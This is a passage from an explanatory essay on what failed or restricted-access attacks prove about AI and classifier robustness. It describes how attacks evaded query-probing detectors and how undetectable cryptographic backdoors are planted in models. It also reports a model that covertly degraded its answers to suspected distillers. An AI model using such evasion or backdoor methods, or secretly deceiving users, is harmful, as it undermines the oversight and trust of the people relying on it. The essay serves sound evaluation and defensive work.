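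Some attackers may not need to send any queries. *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) reports that buying conversations other people have had with a model remains hard to prevent. Three years earlier, Grosse and colleagues found that outsiders could see a model's outputs but not submit inputs in about 10% of their sample. They recommended that researchers study theft by attackers who can only see outputs.

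#### Detecting repeated probing

A company can also look for queries that resemble an attack. Someone searching for a classifier's boundary submits many slight variations of the same input, which ordinary users seldom do. An early defence, PRADA, checked each user's queries separately for such patterns, so an attacker could avoid it by spreading queries across many accounts. A later defence, Blacklight, compares queries across all accounts and rejects those that are too similar.

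Attackers can learn from rejections. An attack called OARS used Blacklight's rejections to find how different its queries had to be, and got past it. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues later beat Blacklight without using the rejections. They think defences of this kind are necessary, because an attacker who always gets a truthful answer will eventually find the boundary, but insufficient, because attackers who adapt get around any fixed rule. Their own defence also adapts, and it withstood OARS. Stricter detection makes a system more likely to mishandle innocent queries.

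A system can hide that it has detected an attack by giving misleading answers. Anthropic tried this with Claude Fable 5, which silently gave worse answers to suspected distillers. Researchers objected that this could corrupt their evaluations without their knowledge. AI Brief's *Anthropic reverses Claude Fable's invisible anti-distillation guardrail* (2026) reports that the company apologised in June and said it would openly pass such queries to another model. Three months later, the NSA, CISA and the FBI recommended that companies subtly alter their responses to suspected distillers. The agencies also say that distillers already check the quality of the responses they receive to spot such countermeasures, so honest researchers might be the most likely to be fooled.

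### When is the assumption sound?

Whether a tester can safely assume that attackers see only outputs depends first on who the attackers are. The assumption is reasonable for a dishonest customer of the refund gate who acts alone and knows no one at the shop. It is not reasonable for an employee, a rival with money for thousands of accounts, or anyone who can install the product on their own computer. If the system is built on a public model, even the lone customer can inspect a closely related model.

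The tester also needs to know how long the secret has to last. Suppose the code gate, with its 1,024 possible codes, allows each account ten claims a day, and the shop changes the code every 30 days. An attacker with one account gets 300 attempts before the code changes and has about a 29% chance of finding it. Four accounts allow 1,200 attempts, which is enough to try every code. The shop could change the code daily, but the owner of a large model can't do the same with its weights, which may have to stay secret for as long as the model is in use.

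Finally, the tester has to consider what happens if the assumption turns out to be wrong. Raff and colleagues offer a simple way to decide whether protection against attacks is worth a loss of accuracy. Let A be the ordinary model's accuracy, p the share of inputs that are attacks, and z the accuracy that a more robust model gives up. Assume that every attack fools the ordinary model and that the robust one makes mistakes on attacks only as often as on other inputs. If all errors cost the same, the robust model is worth having when

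z < A × p

If a model is 95% accurate and 1% of its inputs are attacks, a defense is worthwhile only if it lowers accuracy by less than one percentage point. That helps to explain why Raff and colleagues advise most companies against building one. But if a successful attack does 100 times as much harm as an ordinary mistake, a defense can lower accuracy by almost 48 points and still be worthwhile.

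A wrongly paid refund is closer to the first case. The shop loses some money, notices, and changes the cut-off, so a test in which the attacker sees one word per claim is probably good enough. If one successful attack could do serious and lasting harm, the tester should also run attacks with full access to the system's design and, for a trained model, its weights.

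## What does it show when no restricted adversary succeeds?

Suppose a tester shows several attackers only "approved" or "declined", and none of them gets an improper refund from the gate. This null result is some evidence that the gate is robust, but it covers only the attackers who took part, and they may have failed because they were weak.

### Why successes carry over and failures don't

If one of the attackers had succeeded, the tester would have learned about many others as well. Someone who could also see the fraud score could ignore it, submit the same claims and get the same refund. Write V(O) for the highest success rate that any attacker can reach with observation interface O, keeping the goal, prior knowledge, permitted actions and budget fixed. If O⁺ contains every signal in O and possibly others, then

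V(O⁺) ≥ V(O)

An attack that works under O therefore sets a minimum for what attackers can achieve, whether they are limited to O or can see more. When an attack fails, a better attacker might still have succeeded with the same signals, or a better-informed one with more, so the failure sets no maximum in either case.

The inequality assumes that the better-informed attacker can do everything the other one can, so an employee who can read the gate's rules but can't submit a claim doesn't qualify. It also assumes that the attacker can ignore the extra signals without penalty. If reading the fraud score used up one of the attacker's claims, or the gate became stricter whenever somebody looked, seeing more could be a handicap. Finally, V describes the best possible attacker, so a particular attacker with full access may still do worse than one who sees only labels, as happens with gradient masking.

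The attack also has to be one that a real attacker could have found. If the test harness leaked a signal that customers never receive, an attacker outside the test may not be able to repeat the success.

### The bound for zero successes

A clean result does limit how often the tested attackers can succeed. Let p be an attacker's chance of success in one run. If the runs are independent and p is the same in each, the attacker fails in all n of them with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. At the usual 95% confidence level, the tester rules out any p that would produce a clean result less than 5% of the time. The largest remaining value satisfies (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives

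p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, derive this formula for small medical trials in which no patient suffers a particular side effect. For more than about 30 runs, 3/n is close enough. They also use the formula to plan trials. For example, up to 31% of patients on an initial dose of the cancer drug cisplatin permanently lose hearing. If seven patients take it with a protective treatment and none loses hearing, researchers can conclude with 90% confidence that the rate with the treatment is below 31%. That may justify another trial, but Carter and Woolson warn against inferring from so little data that a treatment is harmless.

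McFadzean uses the same kind of bound for the simulated government with leased authority. The paper on learning adversaries reports no permanent collapse in 90 runs, and an upper limit of about 3.3% on the chance of collapse in a run. The arithmetic is right, but the limit depends heavily on which runs one counts:

| Runs counted | Number | Upper limit at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| The total given in the paper | 90 | 3.3% |
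| Runs with an adversary in the table of results | 70 | 4.2% |
| Runs with an adversary that learns | 30 | 9.5% |
| Runs with any one adversary | 10 | 25.9% |

The pooled figure of 3.3% limits only the average collapse rate over all the adversaries, which can hide a dangerous one. Suppose there are nine adversaries with ten runs each. Eight can never cause a collapse, and the ninth causes one a quarter of the time. The average is 2.8%, which is below the limit, but a real attacker would use the ninth strategy every time. There is a 5.6% chance that the ninth adversary fails in all ten of its runs, and the test would then show no collapses.

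The limit that matters is therefore the one for the worst adversary. In McFadzean's experiment it is 25.9%, because each adversary had only ten runs. Lowering it to 3.3% would have required 90 runs of each adversary.

Pooling runs is also a mistake if they are nearly identical. In McFadzean's reactive experiment, 36 of the 50 runs repeated the baseline, which leaves at most 14 different histories. Counting 14 instead of 50 raises the limit from 5.8% to 19.3%.

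A bound of this kind does not cover adversaries that took no part in the test. The runs are a sample of what the chosen adversaries do, and those adversaries are not a random sample of all possible attackers. At the code gate, a hundred strangers with one guess each would probably all fail, while a former employee who remembered the code would get in at once.

*Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, recommends that when a trial reports no side effects, reviewers ask how many patients the researchers studied, for how long, and how thorough their detection methods were. The formula accounts only for the number of patients.

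### How many queries a rare failure takes

The same formula gives the number of random queries a tester needs to have a 95% chance of seeing a failure that occurs on a fraction ε of inputs:

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − ε)

For a failure on one input in 1,000, that comes to 2,995 queries. For one in a million, it is about three million, yet a system that handles a million queries a day would fail this way about once a day. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) points out that people query language models billions of times daily.

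These figures depend on the test inputs resembling real ones. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) gives the example of a self-driving car whose test data contain very little snow. On nearly every trip, someone who drives only in a snowy region will meet conditions that the test barely covered.

An attacker who learns from the replies can need far fewer queries if a near miss looks different from a distant one. The cut-off gate gives such clues, but the code gate doesn't. When no attacker succeeds, the transcripts can show whether they had such clues. If every reply in a run was "declined", an adaptive attacker behaved as if it had listed its claims in advance, so the tester learned nothing about what it could have done with better clues.

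Srivastava proves that in the worst case, adapting queries to earlier replies doesn't help. The proof scatters hidden triggers so that every new input has the same chance ε of being one, whatever the earlier replies were. An attacker with m queries then finds a trigger with probability at most mε. If ε is 1 in 1,000, an attacker with 125 queries has at most a 12.5% chance of finding one.

But the same scattering limits the harm. On average, users encounter triggers only as often as the tester does, so a tester who wrongly declares the system safe has underestimated the risk by about ε. That error might not matter for a refund gate, but it would for a failure so serious that one case in a thousand is too many.

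### Failures that have not happened yet

When a system's outputs are random, a tester can also miss a rare failure by submitting the input that causes it and receiving a harmless answer by luck. Angell and colleagues gave five small language models 313 undisguised harmful requests. They first recorded one answer per request, always taking the model's most likely next word, and then drew 10,000 random answers to each.

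| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, one try | Within 10,000 tries |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

An automatic judge decided which answers were harmful, and even rare mistakes add up over 10,000 tries per request. If the judge wrongly flagged one in 10,000 harmless answers, it would flag at least one answer for 63% of requests even if every answer were harmless. The low figure for Olmo suggests that the judge made fewer mistakes than that, at least on Olmo's answers, but some of the increase may still be due to error.

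A tester doesn't always have to wait for a failure to estimate its rate. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, begin by measuring, for each test prompt, the probability p that the model responds with the unwanted behaviour. Most of these probabilities are tiny, but the largest ones grow in a regular way as the number of prompts increases. Jones and colleagues convert each probability into a score,

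ψ = −log(−log p)

and fit a straight line to the ten highest scores, plotted against the logarithm of how rare such a score is. Extending the line shows how bad the worst prompt in a much larger set is likely to be.

The forecasting method was tested on whether older Claude models would give out information about dangerous substances. When 900 prompts were used to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value, compared with 72% across all the sizes tested. About a third of the forecasts were too low, which is more dangerous than being too high.

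Such a forecast can make a null result much more informative. A tester whose prompts all failed can still find out whether the best of them had a one-in-a-hundred or a one-in-a-billion chance of succeeding. But Jones and colleagues mostly read these probabilities from the model itself. A tester who sees only answers has to estimate them by asking the same question hundreds of times, a method Jones and colleagues also tried on a smaller scale. The forecasts also assume that future prompts come from the same source as the test prompts, so they don't cover an attacker who thinks of a new approach.

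Angell and colleagues need fewer samples because they can access the model's internals. They alter its activations to produce an unsafe version, sample harmful answers from that version, and correct for how much less likely the original is to produce each one. If the unsafe version responds harmfully one time in ten, and the original is a thousand times less likely to give each of those answers, the original's rate is one in 10,000. This took 10 to 20 times fewer samples than repeatedly asking the original model. They also found that harmless rewordings of a request could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, so a precise estimate for one wording may not hold for another.

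### Triggers that no amount of querying will find

Some failures can't be found with any realistic number of queries. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that hires an outside firm to train a program for approving loans. The firm plants a backdoor, then charges rejected applicants for advice on how to guarantee approval by changing a few digits of their application, such as the last digits of the loan amount.

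The backdoor relies on a digital signature scheme. Whoever has the secret key can sign any message, anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, and forging one without the secret key would take an impractical amount of computation. The firm makes the program check whether certain digits of the application form a valid signature for the rest of it. If they do, the program gives the answer the firm wants. Otherwise it behaves exactly as it did before. The bank would have to forge a signature to find even one application on which the program misbehaves.

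The proof therefore assumes that secure signature schemes exist, a standard assumption in cryptography. A long secret password hidden in the same digits would be nearly as hard to find by querying. But with a signature, someone who gets hold of a few doctored applications still can't produce a new one.

A bank that could read the program might notice the signature check. But for two simple kinds of model, Goldwasser and colleagues describe backdoors that stay hidden even from someone who has the weights and the training data. The firm follows the normal training procedure on the normal data and tampers only with the random numbers. These proofs rest on other cryptographic assumptions. They imply that it could be impossible, in any practical amount of time, to distinguish a classifier with an adversarial example close to every input from a perfectly robust one.

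Srivastava reaches a similar conclusion about a model that misbehaves when one half of its input matches a secret function of the other half. Random test inputs almost never match, but someone with the right key can make every real input match. The result depends on the tester being unable to compute the function. A tester who could would choose one half of an input, compute the other and trigger the failure on the first try.

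Another of Srivastava's theorems needs no cryptography. Suppose a hidden trigger is present in a fraction ε of test inputs but a larger fraction δ of real ones, and the system is otherwise identical to a safe one. A tester who draws m random test inputs misses the trigger with probability (1 − ε)ᵐ, and then has no way to tell the two systems apart. If L is the extra harm on a triggered input, on a scale from 0 to 1, the tester's estimate of the real risk will be wrong, for at least one of the two systems, by an average of at least

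(δL/4) × (1 − ε)ᵐ

If a tester makes 100 queries, and a trigger that causes the maximum harm appears in one test input in 1,000 but in half of all real inputs, the two possible values of the true risk differ by 0.5. The error in estimating that risk is then at least 0.11.

### What the proofs leave open

These theorems show that systems with undetectable failures can exist, not that an ordinary refund gate or chatbot is one of them. In the loan example, someone deliberately plants the trigger and makes sure nothing else changes. Nobody designs accidental flaws to be hidden, and they often affect whole families of similar inputs, so a searching attacker has near misses to follow. The attackers who broke most of 12 published defences for language models didn't need to forge anything.

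How much a failed attack shows depends heavily on who built the system. A shop that bought its gate from a supplier it doesn't trust can't rule out a backdoor by querying the gate, however long the test runs. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest ways to make a backdoor harmless without finding it, such as having the supplier prove that it carried out the training correctly, or adding random noise to every input. The noise works only if the shop knows roughly how much the backdoor needs to change an input.

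How the trigger got into the system also matters. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers attackers who can influence a model only through the labels of some of its training examples. For the backdoor to work, the model has to learn the trigger rule from those examples. A defender with the same number of labelled examples can run the same training and learn the rule too. If the rule is too hard to learn, the attacker can't install it. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, Kaneko found no working backdoor that the defender could not reconstruct.

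Kaneko's result rules out cryptographic strength for a common type of backdoor, but it doesn't help a tester who can only query the model. Kaneko's defender has the model's weights and a set of known triggers, while a tester with a null result has never seen a trigger.

### A strong gate or a weak attacker?

The simplest way to check the attackers is to run them against a target that should be easy to break. The fixed attack never worked even on undefended GPT-5 Mini, so its failure against the defended version is not evidence that the defence works.

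A more demanding check is to plant flaws and see how many the attackers find. The tester could secretly add a rule that approves any claim for an amount ending in 37 cents, then remove it after the test. Suppose the tester initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the real gate has a flaw about as hard to find as the planted ones. If the attackers find 90% of the planted flaws, finding none in the real gate lowers that probability to 9%. If they find only 20% of the planted flaws, it lowers the probability only to 44%.

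In *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, Jung and Szyller (2026) planted weak spots, called canaries, in image classifiers. They picked 1% of the training images, choosing ones that seemed close to the boundary between two classes, and gave each the most plausible wrong label. They trained the classifier with one of three standard defences and checked which of the wrong labels it had learned. For the images whose wrong labels it had learned, an attacker with full access to the classifier looked for a tiny change that would restore the correct label. They compared this with an ordinary attack that could make changes of the same size to images the classifier had labelled correctly.

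| Defence | Ordinary attack success | Wrong labels learned | Canaries changed back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Madry adversarial training | 36.82% | 67.40% | 91.10% |
| MART | 35.49% | 80.60% | 88.59% |
| TRADES | 38.65% | 98.00% | 64.29% |

The three defences look almost the same on the ordinary attack, but they differ by up to 27 percentage points on the canaries. With the Madry defence, the attacker could restore 61.13% of the canaries using half the permitted change.

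The 91.10% figure shows that this attack finds most weak spots of one known kind. It doesn't estimate how often the defence fails on normal images, because the canaries were designed to be weak. Jung and Szyller tested only attackers with full access, although they think the method would also work with black-box ones. Running a label-only attacker on the same canaries would be a good way to measure how strongly its failure to find a flaw suggests that there is none. As in blind auditing exercises, though, the planted flaws have to resemble the real ones.

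The study also covers two defences that come with a certificate, a guarantee that no change below a stated size can alter the label of a particular image. No attack on a canary succeeded within its certified limit. Such a guarantee is much stronger than a null result because it doesn't depend on what the attacker can see or how skilled the attacker is. But the certified limit can be small. For one defence, it averaged 0.449 for ordinary images and 0.061 for canaries. For the other, about 4.6% of canaries had no guarantee.

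Raising the query budget tests whether the attackers failed because they ran out of attempts. If they still fail with ten times the budget, and get no closer than before, the original limit probably wasn't what stopped them.

The tester can also repeat the attack with more access. If attackers who have read the rules get through, the gate was relying on secrecy, and the shop has to consider how long the secret will last. If they fail, the original null result becomes more credible, because they could do anything an outsider could. They still have to be skilled enough to use what they see, so it is worth planting flaws in this test too.

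### Rewriting "the system is robust"

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) asks how much weight a single test result can carry before anyone combines it with other evidence. A reader can judge this only if the claim includes the conditions of the test. For the refund gate, "the system is robust" might become:

> Two attackers tried to get version 4 of the gate to approve refunds that the shop's policy excludes. One was a language model that revised its claims after each reply, and the other was a program that submitted random variations. Each made 100 independent runs of up to 50 claims. Both had the public refund policy and 10,000 past decisions, but not the gate's rules. They saw only "approved" or "declined", after the same delay as a customer. Neither got an improper refund. With 95% confidence, each would succeed in at most 3.0% of such runs. In a separate test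 under the same conditions, the language model found 17 of 20 planted flaws and the random program found 6. We did not test employees, attackers with several accounts, or anyone who had seen the rules.

The longer version also prevents some bad comparisons. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) argues that attack success rates often don't justify concluding that one system is safer than another. Attacks on two gates can both have a 0% success rate even though one gate faced the language model and the other only the random program.

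A clean result in 100 runs can't rule out a success rate as high as 3.0%. At that rate, an attacker who made another 100 runs would have a 95% chance of getting at least one improper refund.
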